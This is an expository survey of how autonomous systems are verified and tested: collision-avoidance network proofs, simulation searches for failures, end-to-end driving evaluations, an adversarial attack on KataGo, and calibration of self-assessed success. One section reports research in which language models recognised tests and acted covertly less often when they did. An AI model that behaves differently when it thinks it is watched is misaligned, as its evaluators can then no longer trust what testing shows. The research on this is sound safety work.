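Julian and Kochenderfer had more success with two simpler systems of their own. Each network has three inputs and five layers of 25 units.

Their method works forward in time and leaves the networks unchanged. It divides the possible encounters into small cells and uses ReluVal to find every instruction a network could give anywhere in each cell. It then assumes that the drone might receive any of these instructions at any point in the cell, and marks every cell the aircraft could reach in the next second. It repeats this until the set of marked cells stops changing. If none of the marked cells contains a near collision, none can occur.

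This exaggerates what the aircraft can do, so a successful proof is reliable, but a failed proof does not show that the system is dangerous. By contrast, the collisions Bak and Tran found are real flight paths that anyone can replay.

Checking the system for climbs and descents took 52.5 million queries to ReluVal, which ran for 5.5 processor-hours. Julian and Kochenderfer proved the system safe against an intruder in level flight, even when the drone's acceleration differed from the intended value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but the proof failed at a difference of 6. The intended acceleration for an ordinary climb is 12.2 feet per second squared.

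The proof also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. If the intruder was slightly above, the system ordered a descent, but a pilot still following an older instruction might climb past the intruder. The system would then order a climb, and the two aircraft could keep crossing each other's altitude. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof for the learned policy by adding a short scripted rule that blocks a second reversal.

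The system for turns was much harder to analyse. The proof required 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours, with the drone's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet at each one-second step, which is enough to allow for movement between steps. Even if the aircraft flew straight at each other, the gap would shrink by only 385 feet before the next step, leaving 661 feet.

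The turning proof failed when turn rates could vary even slightly. The researchers had to retrain the networks to alert more often before the proof could allow variations of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Allowing position errors of up to 5% made the queries take about a hundred times longer, and the proof failed again because in many cells the network might output either a strong left or a strong right turn.

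Clavière and colleagues applied a forward method to the actual ACAS Xu networks, with the drone at 700 feet per second, the intruder at 600 and both at the same altitude. They followed the aircraft continuously instead of once a second. In about 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the possible starting states, and for around 75% of those in which the intruder approached from the left or right. The remaining states may be safe or unsafe, and Clavière and colleagues suggest handing control to a more robust system whenever the drone enters one of them.

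The analyses of turning differ so much in their conditions that their results do not conflict:

| Analysis | Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, own networks | 200 | 185 | Proved safe |
| Clavière and colleagues, ACAS Xu networks | 700 | 600 | 90.3% of starting states proved safe |
| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu networks | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Collisions found |
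| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu networks with rounding | 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Proved safe |
| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu networks with rounding | 200 | 185 | Proved safe |

These proofs need far less human labour than the safe regions for the table, because a computer does nearly all the work. But each proof applies to only one set of trained networks. If engineers retrain a network, they have to rerun the whole analysis, and it may fail where it succeeded before.

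### How far proof reaches now

Tools for verifying single neural networks have improved through an annual competition, in which they check what a network outputs for a given range of inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The teams had to fix their tools' settings before they saw the final tests, and all the tools ran on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle. A closed-loop proof may require billions of these checks, so a faster tool helps, but winning the competition doesn't show that an aircraft is safe.

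Rounding the inputs overcomes the obstacle of network size, because a computer can run even a large network quickly, but the number of inputs then becomes the main obstacle. If each input has 100 possible values after rounding, five inputs give 10¹⁰ combinations and ten give 10²⁰. Working backwards from collisions reduces these numbers, but each added input still multiplies them by the same factor.

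Engineers can also replace the network with a decision tree, which is easier to analyse. They record the network's decisions in many situations and train the tree to imitate them. The tree is a branching series of questions, such as "is the intruder closer than two miles?", and each path ends in one action. A model checker can analyse a small tree in much the same way as the cargo drone's script, even though no person wrote the tree.

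The proof then covers the tree, not the network. If the two disagree in one situation in 50, a collision may occur in that one, so engineers have to install the tree itself in the aircraft. This may reduce performance. Julian and Kochenderfer cite earlier work in which neural networks compressed the collision avoidance table better than decision trees did. A tree that closely imitates a complicated policy may also need too many branches for anyone to read.

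### Cameras

Collision avoidance is a favourable case for proof because a few numbers describe the whole encounter, whereas a camera produces far more. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate that there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, add that a network for images can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks.

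It is also hard to specify what to prove, because no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a lane marking. But it is easy to specify how accurate the network should be. For example, it should estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane to within 20 centimetres. Several groups therefore replace the camera and the network in the proof with an assumption, called a perception contract, about the size of the error. They then prove that the car stays in its lane as long as the assumption holds.

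A contract can allow larger errors in some positions than in others, instead of setting a single limit. One group has used contracts to work out the ranges of daylight and sun angle in which an aircraft can land itself safely by camera. Engineers can then derive that part of the operating domain from the analysis instead of choosing it by judgement.

No tool can prove the contract from the network alone, because the contract compares the network's estimate with the aircraft's true position, which is not in the image file. Researchers have to measure the network's errors on images for which they know the true position. The theorem about the car is mathematically proved, but its main assumption rests on a sample of images, which gives limited evidence about rare failures.

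Some researchers build this uncertainty into the calculation. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, they count how often the network gives each estimate at each true position, such as "left of centre" when the aircraft is on the centre line. They turn these frequencies into probabilities and use a model checker such as PRISM to calculate the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. One version also gives confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images. These calculations assume that the images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

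Other researchers train a second network to generate the images that the camera would produce from each position. The input is then a few numbers again, and the tools for networks can analyze both networks together. The resulting proof applies only to the generated images, so it does not cover a puddle or a shadow that never appears in them.

### Agents based on language models

In the emergency landing design of Ortiz and colleagues, a vision-language model ranks possible landing sites. A growing number of autonomous systems, known as agents, similarly use large language models to choose their next action. Current proof methods do not work on these models, and the number of parameters is only one of the reasons.

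Size is still a serious problem. The solvers described above work because a network becomes linear once each unit is known to be on or off. Language models also multiply computed values by one another, so their equations stay nonlinear even then, and the solver has to approximate them. The errors build up over many layers until the calculated limits are too loose to prove anything.

Rounding inputs overcomes the problem of size for a collision avoidance network, but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 fragments. Rounding reduces such numbers only when neighbouring inputs call for the same action. Two drone positions 50 feet apart usually do, but "land at the hospital" and "do not land at the hospital" are nearly the same text and call for opposite actions. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of everything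 that might answer the agent, including the people who write to it. Bak and Tran could use a few equations to describe an intruder that flies straight, but nobody has equations that predict what people will write in a conversation.

Even with unlimited computing power, engineers could prove only that a policy meets requirements they can state mathematically. They can state "keep the aircraft 500 feet apart" that way, but not "choose a sensible place to land." They can state some narrower requirements exactly, such as never descending over a lake that appears on the map. But they can enforce such a requirement by checking each command before the drone carries it out, without proving anything about the model that produced it.

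## Simulation experiments that search for failures

Engineers who cannot prove that a policy is safe can run it in a simulator and look for situations that make it fail. If failures are rare, random tests seldom find them, so most searches use the result of each test to choose the next one.

### How a search finds a failure

A search needs a simulator, a score for how close each test came to failure, and an optimiser that picks new tests likely to come closer. Suppose the cargo drone flies at 100 knots from A towards B, 50 nautical miles away, with enough charge for 45 minutes. A tailwind of w knots helps it along. After m minutes the link rule turns it round, and it flies home against the same wind. It has covered m(100 + w)/60 nautical miles and returns at 100 − w knots, so the charge left when it reaches A, in minutes, is

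45 − 200m / (100 − w).

This is the score, and a negative score means the drone cannot get home. A real simulator would calculate the score by simulating the mission, and the optimiser would receive only that score.

A genetic algorithm combines values from promising tests to try to produce one with a worse outcome. Suppose that in one test the wind is 20 knots and the drone turns back after 10 minutes, with 20 minutes of charge left when it gets home. In another, the wind is 5 knots and it turns back after 20 minutes, with about 3 minutes left. Combining the wind from the first test with the timing from the second gives a flight that runs out of charge 5 minutes from home. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the full loop, in which the optimiser generates new tests by combining and slightly altering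 old ones, runs the policy on each, saves those where the policy fails, selects the most promising of the rest and repeats the process until the testing budget runs out.

In *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024) instead use the cross-entropy method, also used in importance sampling, and shift each round of tests towards the highest-scoring tests from the previous round. They want to find the border between correct and incorrect behaviour as well as individual failures. For the drone, the border is m = 22.5 − 0.225w, where m is the minute at which it turns back and w is the wind speed in knots. In a 20-knot wind, the drone cannot get home if it turns back after minute 18. Litton and colleagues then train a classifier on cases the search found on both sides of the border, and this classifier could later warn of a coming failure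 in operation.

Two numbers describe each of the drone's tests. A test that specifies how every other vehicle moves at every moment needs far more numbers. For such tests, testers often train a second neural network to control those vehicles and reward it for causing failures.

### What a search that finds nothing shows

An optimiser can use a score to guide its search only where the score changes. The drone's eight-bit counter returns to zero after 255 seconds without a link, but outages of 40 and 250 seconds produce the same behaviour, so their scores do not direct the search towards 256. The cross-entropy method stops when its best group has not improved for several rounds, so it could stop before finding the fault. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither genetic searches nor trained adversaries can guarantee finding the most dangerous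 scenarios.

A search that finds no failures shows only that one optimiser, with one score, one range of conditions and one budget, found none. It does not give a failure rate, because the optimiser did not draw its tests from the operational profile. The result is stronger evidence if the same search, on the same budget, has already found faults that engineers planted in the system.

A system may also pass a test by luck. Li and colleagues consider a car that joins a main road while another car approaches on it at the same speed. If the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of the point where the roads meet, the cars can collide only when their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. A car that ignored traffic completely would pass every test in which the distances differ by more than 10 metres.

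The failures that a search finds need checking too, because it is easy to set up a crash that no driver could avoid. In counts collected by Li and colleagues, other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents in one simulated set, 151 of the 192 found by a search tool called AV-Fuzzer, and 10 of the 31 found by another, DriveFuzz. A third tool, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents, of which only four were distinct. A long list of failures can therefore reveal little about the system under test.

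### Tests that are hard but passable

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) calculates its tests instead of searching for them. It reduces the variety of roads to three situations: following a road, merging into one and crossing one. This reduction relies on a separate theorem that a journey is safe if each of its stretches is, provided all vehicles follow the rules. Li, Sifakis and colleagues first tested four modular systems, in which separate programs perceive the road, plan and control the car. The tests exposed accidents, software failures and traffic violations in all four.

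Each test of merging or crossing involves three vehicles. The car under test must give way to an arriving car, which travels at the speed limit. A third car stands still in its path beyond the junction. The car under test can wait, or it can go if it has time to get clear and room to stop afterwards. If it needs 4 seconds to get clear and the arriving car travels at 10 metres per second, the arriving car must be at least 40 metres away. If it then needs 6 metres to stop, the stationary car must be at least 6 metres past the junction. The hardest test that the car can still pass puts the other two cars exactly at these limits.

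*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to learned systems. An end-to-end system uses neural networks for nearly every step from sensor data to driving. Of the four tested, MILE outputs steering and acceleration directly, while Transfuser, InterFuser and LMDrive output a path for an ordinary controller to follow. LMDrive contains a large language model, and InterFuser has a hand-built safety module that adjusts its speed.

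The researchers tested merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. They varied the distance to the arriving car, usually from 0 to 40 metres, and the distance to the stationary car from 0 to 520 metres. The car under test started at rest or at 4 metres per second, except in the lane changes, where it was always moving. A copy of the same system drove the arriving car, so any accident counted against that system. The simulator, Carla, can produce different sensor data for the same situation, so they ran each test five times.

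InterFuser's merging test at 4 metres per second covered 163 combinations of distances in 815 runs, and 21 of the combinations led to at least one collision. In 13 of those, the arriving car was 7.5 metres away. At that distance, InterFuser usually pulled out and left the other car too little room to brake. In another merging test, five runs of a single combination had four different outcomes: InterFuser waited safely, merged safely, hit the other car, and was hit by it.

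All four systems failed most often around the point where the right decision changes from waiting to going. LMDrive also turned right at junctions when its route went straight on, and sometimes drove onto the pavement. At yield signs, none of the four learned systems reliably waited safely when it should have, whereas three of the four modular systems did. Overall, however, Li and colleagues found that the two designs had comparable failure rates and considered them indistinguishable in their ability to handle critical situations.

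The learned systems in this comparison could reach only 4 to 6.5 metres per second, and Li and colleagues warn that such low speeds can hide faults. All eight are open systems, so the results do not transfer directly to commercial driverless cars.

The same study ran the learned systems through the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores long drives through simulated traffic. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no merging accidents on the Leaderboard, although the calculated tests had found some for all four systems. Transfuser ranked second on the Leaderboard even though it caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic.

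The calculated tests also missed a fault. InterFuser and MILE did well in them at traffic lights because they usually crossed before the cross traffic got its green light. Further checks showed that both would drive through a red light. They had passed by always going, which is often right at the moment when the light changes, and the tests concentrated on that moment. The Leaderboard did record cars running red lights. Each method missed faults that the other caught easily, so an engineer who used only one would have thought the systems had fewer faults than they did.

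### Passing the hard test and failing an easy one

The wider study, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, brings together the results for all eight systems. The percentages below are the share of tests in which a system failed at the change from waiting to going. "Stays put" means the system never went, even when it safely could, and "fails throughout" means it failed whatever the distances.

| System | Design | Merging | Lane change | Yield sign | Traffic lights |
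|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | Modular | 18.0% | Stays put | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | Modular | 9.0% | 17.5%; stays put from 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | Stays put from 2 of 4 starts |
| LGSVL | Modular | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Fails throughout |
| InterFuser | Learned | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE | Learned | 9.5% | Stays put | 60.3% | 16.0% |
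| Transfuser | Learned | 6.8% | Stays put | 71.5% | Stays put |
| LMDrive | Learned | 2.5% | Stays put | Fails throughout | Fails throughout |

Here Carla and LGSVL are the driving programs built into the simulators with the same names. The study gives rates but not the number of tests behind each. The researchers deliberately chose distances near the limit of what is possible, so the rates are not crash rates for ordinary driving.

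The wider study lists Transfuser's waiting at the traffic lights as a fault, which looks unfair. Transfuser could travel there at no more than 4 metres per second, so it needed about 5.5 seconds to cover the distance of about 22 metres, and the lights allowed only 5. The evaluation of the four learned systems therefore treats the waiting as correct.

The wider study mainly aimed to check two assumptions that allow testers to stop early. The first, which the researchers call rationality, is that a system that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones of the same kind. They define one test as easier than another if every way of driving that is safe in the harder test is also safe in the easier one. For example, if a car can merge safely with the arriving car 30 metres away, the same acceleration would also be safe with that car 40 metres away. If a system is rational, testers can therefore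 run a few tests at the limit and skip the easier ones.

Five of the eight systems broke this assumption. InterFuser merged safely in every run when the arriving car was 10, 15 or 20 metres away and the stationary car was at least 40 metres away. When the arriving car was 25 metres away and the stationary car was 280 metres away, one run in five ended in a collision. All four learned systems had failures of this type, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the scenarios where they occurred. Apollo was the only modular system with such failures, which occurred in 3.9% of its lane changes.

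This is the clearest difference between the designs in either study, but it comes from only eight systems. If five of the eight were irrational for reasons unrelated to their design, all four learned systems would be among them about one time in 14. A real difference is plausible because an engineer can write a rule that compares the available gap with the required gap, and such a rule cannot accept 20 metres and reject 25. Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee the same for an end-to-end system. LMDrive, for example, merged ahead of a car 35 metres away but waited when the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, which should have made no difference.

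### When a test stops standing for its neighbours

The other assumption is determinacy, which would let a pass on one manoeuvre count as a pass from every state along the way. Suppose a car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for the first second, to avoid jolting its passengers, and then at 8. A test starts it at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 34 metres ahead. In the first second it covers 18 metres and slows to 16 metres per second. It then needs 16²/(2 × 8) = 16 metres to stop, so it stops just as it reaches the obstacle and passes the test.

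At one point in that test, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second with 16 metres to go, and it stopped in time. If a new test begins in that state, the car again brakes gently for the first second, covering 14 metres and slowing only to 12 metres per second. It then needs another 9 metres to stop but has only 2, so it hits the obstacle at more than 10 metres per second. A tester who concluded from the first test that the car can always stop from that state would be wrong. Such a crash could easily happen on a road, where something may appear 16 metres ahead of a car that has not yet begun to brake.

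Nothing in this example is learned or random. The car's response depends on how long it has been braking, which the tester left out of the description of its state. If the tester adds braking time, the earlier test again covers the states the car passes through. If the car had braked at a constant rate, speed and distance would have been enough.

The real systems behaved much like this one. In the first test, Apollo and Autoware, both modular systems, braked to a stop from 30 metres per second. In the second, they began braking at 27.5 metres per second. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop than it had needed from that speed in the first test, and Autoware needed 22.1 metres more. Seven of the eight systems, all but LGSVL, failed the determinacy check for braking, and all eight failed it for acceleration.

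A failure of the acceleration check can also cause a crash. In one test, the Carla system started 11.05 metres from a junction at 5.0 metres per second, accelerated across and stopped safely behind the stationary car. When it had travelled 2.7 metres in that test, its speed was 6.3 metres per second and the arriving car was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly those values, the system accelerated more gently and collided with the arriving car.

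So written rules and an explicit planner do not guarantee determinacy. To fix this, Li and colleagues propose designing the program to calculate each next step only from the present state of the car and its surroundings. If a system needs memory, testers have to include that memory in the state, as they did with the cargo drone's latch. They can find a script's stored values by reading its code. Some learned policies also store a memory of earlier inputs, but as long lists of numbers with no stated meaning, so a tester cannot easily tell which numbers matter.

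A system that fails the check may still be safe. For example, gentle initial braking is reasonable if the car starts braking early enough. But the engineers can no longer infer one result from another, so they need most of the tests that such inferences had seemed to make unnecessary.

### Unusual play against Go programs

A system that performs well on average can still have a fault that a determined opponent can find. The best-known example is from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a learned program that plays far better than any human. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of it and rewarded the second program for winning.

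The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. Its most effective method was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The same method worked on other strong Go programs, and a skilled human player learned to use it without a computer's help.

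KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself during training, but such rings hardly ever formed in those games, so they provided almost no evidence about how it would handle one.

Tseng and colleagues tried three defences against this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, trained it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and switched it to a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks that the researchers already knew, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

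Testers learn little by repeating the old attack after a repair, so they have to search again with an attacker trained against the repaired program. An engineer can find and correct a faulty rule in a script, but nobody can locate the part of KataGo that misjudges rings.

### When the simulator is wrong

In Go, the simulator is the game itself, but a simulated flight only resembles a real one, and small differences can matter near the border between success and failure. Suppose cold weather cuts the drone's charge from 45 minutes to 42, but the simulator leaves this out. If the drone turns back at minute 17 in a 20-knot wind, the round trip takes 42.5 minutes. The simulated drone gets home with 2.5 minutes of charge left, while the real one runs out on the way.

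Fremont, Kim and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They chose tests in the LGSVL simulator and repeated them on a track with a real car running Apollo. In a small sample, roughly 60% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Simulation was useful for choosing which tests to run, but some of its results were wrong, and the error is more serious when a test passes in simulation and fails in reality.

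Searching for failures can make simulator errors more harmful. An optimiser looks for the lowest score, whether the cause is a weakness in the system or an error in the simulator. If a simulator exaggerates how far a car slides on wet roads, the search will concentrate on wet-road crashes. If it underestimates the sliding, the search will move away from the conditions that most need testing. Engineers can find the first error by repeating simulated crashes on a track. To find the second, they also have to repeat a sample of the tests that the car passed in simulation.

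The driving systems can be unrealistic as well. Li and colleagues note that some simulated cars accelerate much faster or more slowly than real ones, which can make a dangerous gap look safe or a safe gap look impossible.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

Even a perfect simulator shows how a system behaves in use only if the system behaves the same way in tests. Scripted systems don't always do so. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Because that condition was written into the program, an inspector with the code could have found it. A learned policy might respond to signs of a test without anyone having intended it, and no line of code would show this.

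Researchers have measured the effect in large language models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published experiments on models trained not to act covertly. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they did so more often after the training. They acted covertly less often when their reasoning mentioned a test. The training greatly reduced covert behaviour in the experiments, but part of the reduction may have come from the models recognising the tests. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test.

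Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 950 of them as tests, and behaves differently when it does. Only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in use is about 6%, not the 0.3% it would be if all 1,000 counted. In practice testers would not know which 50 to count, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

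These measurements concern language models and do not show that a driving or flying system does the same. The danger is greatest for agents that read text, because they can recognise a test from an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient temptation. Searching for failures adds to the danger, because an optimiser that looks for extreme cases tends to produce situations unlike ordinary use. Testers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real operation. They can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare what the system does.

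## How well systems judge their own capability and risk

The cargo drone's rules depend on the drone's estimates of its own capability, such as whether airport C is still in range. Engineers can test these estimates separately from the rules, and what they need for the test depends on how the drone produces the estimates.

The simplest self-check compares a measurement with a limit. For example, a drone might refuse to take off if its battery is below 20% or a motor is too hot. Testers try values at and on either side of each limit, as they would for any scripted rule. They also have to compare the sensor with a more accurate instrument across the full range of temperatures the drone will operate in, and again as the sensor ages.

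A self-check can instead use a model of the task to predict what will happen. The drone could simulate the coming flight a thousand times with different winds and count how often it arrives with its reserve intact. Testers can verify the arithmetic on the ground, but they need records of real flights to check the prediction, because its accuracy depends on how well the model represents the wind and the battery.

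A system can also learn to estimate its chance of success. Engineers record many attempts, label each as a success or a failure, and train a network to predict the label from what the system knew beforehand. They then test the network on attempts left out of the training data. Unlike a task model, the network has no stated assumptions about wind or batteries that an engineer could dispute. The records also contain no evidence about conditions that did not occur during the recorded attempts.

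### A score from simulated outcomes

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a self-check built mainly on a task model, which they call factorised machine self-confidence. It reports on five things:

- Alignment: has the machine understood what the user wants?
- Model validity: does its model match the world?
- Solver quality: is its method of choosing actions good enough for this task?
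- Outcome assessment: are the likely results good enough for the user?
- Past experience: how did similar tasks go?

They give working formulas for outcome assessment and solver quality, and mostly proposals for the other three.

For outcome assessment, the user sets a standard, such as landing with ten minutes of flight time left, and the machine simulates the task many times. Let U be the average amount by which results exceed the standard, counting any shortfall as zero, and L the average shortfall, counting any excess as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

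(U − L) / (U + L),

which is 1 if every result exceeds the standard and −1 if every result falls short.

Suppose the drone lands with 14 minutes left in 75% of the simulated flights and with 8 minutes left in the rest. Then U = 0.75 × 4 = 3 and L = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the score is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. Now suppose it lands with 12.5 minutes left in 96% of flights and runs out of charge in the air in the other 4%. Then U = 0.96 × 2.5 = 2.4 and L = 0.04 × 10 = 0.4. The score is still 0.71, even though the drone now crashes in 4% of flights.

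Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different prospects can share a score, and they offer variants. The choice of formula determines whether the self-check reflects the risk of a rare disaster. One variant uses only the odds of meeting the standard. It does worse in this example because it ranks the drone that sometimes crashes, at 24 to 1, above the drone that always lands, at 3 to 1. Another squares each margin before averaging, so that large shortfalls count for more. The ratio of U to L is then 12 for the drone that always lands and 1.5 for the other.

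The solver quality score compares the rewards that the machine's own method earns in simulation with those of a slower, more thorough method. The machine has no time to run the slower method in operation, so a neural network predicts how well it would have done. The score is

2 / (1 + e^(−5M)), with M = ± H √(d/r).

Here H measures how little the two sets of rewards overlap, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are completely separate. The gap between their averages is d, and r is the range of rewards in the network's training tasks. M is negative if the machine's own method is worse. A score of 1 means the methods are equally good, and a score near 0 means the machine's own is much worse. The published formula reverses the sign and divides M by 5. Both differences appear to be mistakes, because the example values in the same article fit only the version above. A drone that used the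 published formula to check itself would give worse methods higher scores.

In the experiments, a simulated delivery vehicle crosses a road network while a pursuer tries to catch it. On a map with 13 intersections, looking 6 to 10 moves ahead worked about as well as the reference method, which looked 9 moves ahead. On a map with 45 intersections, where the reference method looked 25 moves ahead, looking 10 moves ahead scored 0.43, while looking one move ahead scored 0.83. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that looking moderately far ahead detected enough danger to make the vehicle wait, which reduced its reward. A tester could not have predicted this from the small map or by assuming that more planning always helps.

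### Comparing predictions with results

A confidence score is useful only if it agrees with what happens. The Brier score, a common measure of this agreement, is the average of (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability of success and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose a drone succeeds at 30% of a certain kind of task. If it always states 0.9, its average score is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. If it always states 0.3, the average is 0.21, which is the lowest any single number can achieve, so exaggerating its chances always makes its score worse on average.

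Israelsen and colleagues cite several studies that used this score to compare robots' predictions with simulated or actual results. In another experiment they describe, 255 people recruited online decided whether to approve or cancel simulated deliveries. Those who saw both the outcome and the solver quality scores completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, and a study with robot hardware had similar findings. The scores evidently contained useful information, but an engineer can't tell from supervisors' better decisions how often the robot's predictions were wrong, and needs to know that if no supervisor will be there.

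One method in their survey, by Guyer and Dietterich, uses conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin that will be large enough with a known probability. Suppose engineers record how much each of 99 flights exceeded its predicted flight time, and rank these errors from smallest to largest. If the next flight resembles the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So there is a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the 95th recorded error, and the drone can add that amount to its prediction as a margin. This works even if the original predictions were poor, though the margin will then be large. To get 99.9% instead, the engineers need at least 999 flights. The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, such as when winter arrives, and the next flight no longer resembles the others.

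### Detecting unfamiliar input

Predictions from experience depend on new inputs resembling the training data, so some systems include a detector for inputs that don't. A common detector for image networks treats an image as unfamiliar if the network's highest score for any category is low. Liang, Li and Srikant tested this in 2018 on a network trained to recognise small photographs of animals and vehicles. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 34.7% of images from another collection. Their own method, ODIN, reduced that to 4.3%. Both figures are for a single pair of image collections, and a detector may do much better or worse on another pair.

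Training a model to estimate how probable each image is, and rejecting the improbable ones, can fail badly as a safeguard. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs in their training data.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved that in several general settings, no learning method can be sure of approaching the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs, however much familiar data it receives. This is true, for example, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose 10% of flights in icing conditions produce exactly the same sensor readings as ordinary flights. A detector must either accept those icing flights or reject some ordinary flights along with them. The best compromise depends on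 how common icing is, which cannot be learned from ordinary flights. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which learning is possible, but an engineer has to know that those conditions hold.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be an incomplete self-check. A drone may fly safely past a building painted in a colour it has never seen, and it may crash in gusts that appear throughout its training data.

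### Asking language models for a forecast

Agents built on large language models are easy to test for self-knowledge, because a researcher can ask them how likely they are to succeed at a task and then let them try it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this with 1,140 short programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Every model tested overestimated its success rate, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

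Models also faced a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Half the tasks were within the model's ability, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, it accepted only about half the contracts and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models made approximately rational decisions given their own estimates of success, so their poor decisions came from inaccurate estimates rather than from how they used them.

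More recent studies used longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one copy of a model read a software project, without running any code, and estimate whether another copy would fix a given problem. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave models only the description of a task to carry out by typing computer commands. The table shows how far the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate.

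| Study | Model | Tasks | Success rate | Overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 100 coding tasks | 35% | 35 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 coding tasks | 22% | 77 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 coding tasks | 27% | 37 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 100 command-line tasks | 72.8% | 13 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Tmax-9B | 100 command-line tasks | 55.1% | 22 |
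| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 100 command-line tasks | 42.0% | 38 |

On a harder set of 89 command-line tasks, the three models in the second study lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell, so their overestimates grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. On one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

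In the coding study, the forecasts had Brier scores of 0.33 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.5. If each model had always stated its average success rate, the scores would have been better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A developer who already has test results would therefore get better-calibrated forecasts by using the average than by asking the model. But an average can't show which tasks to refuse, and the models' forecasts helped little with that. When a task the model solved was compared with one it failed, the solved task had the higher forecast 62% of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 53% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 50% for guessing.

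These three models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but found no such trend among GPT or Llama models.

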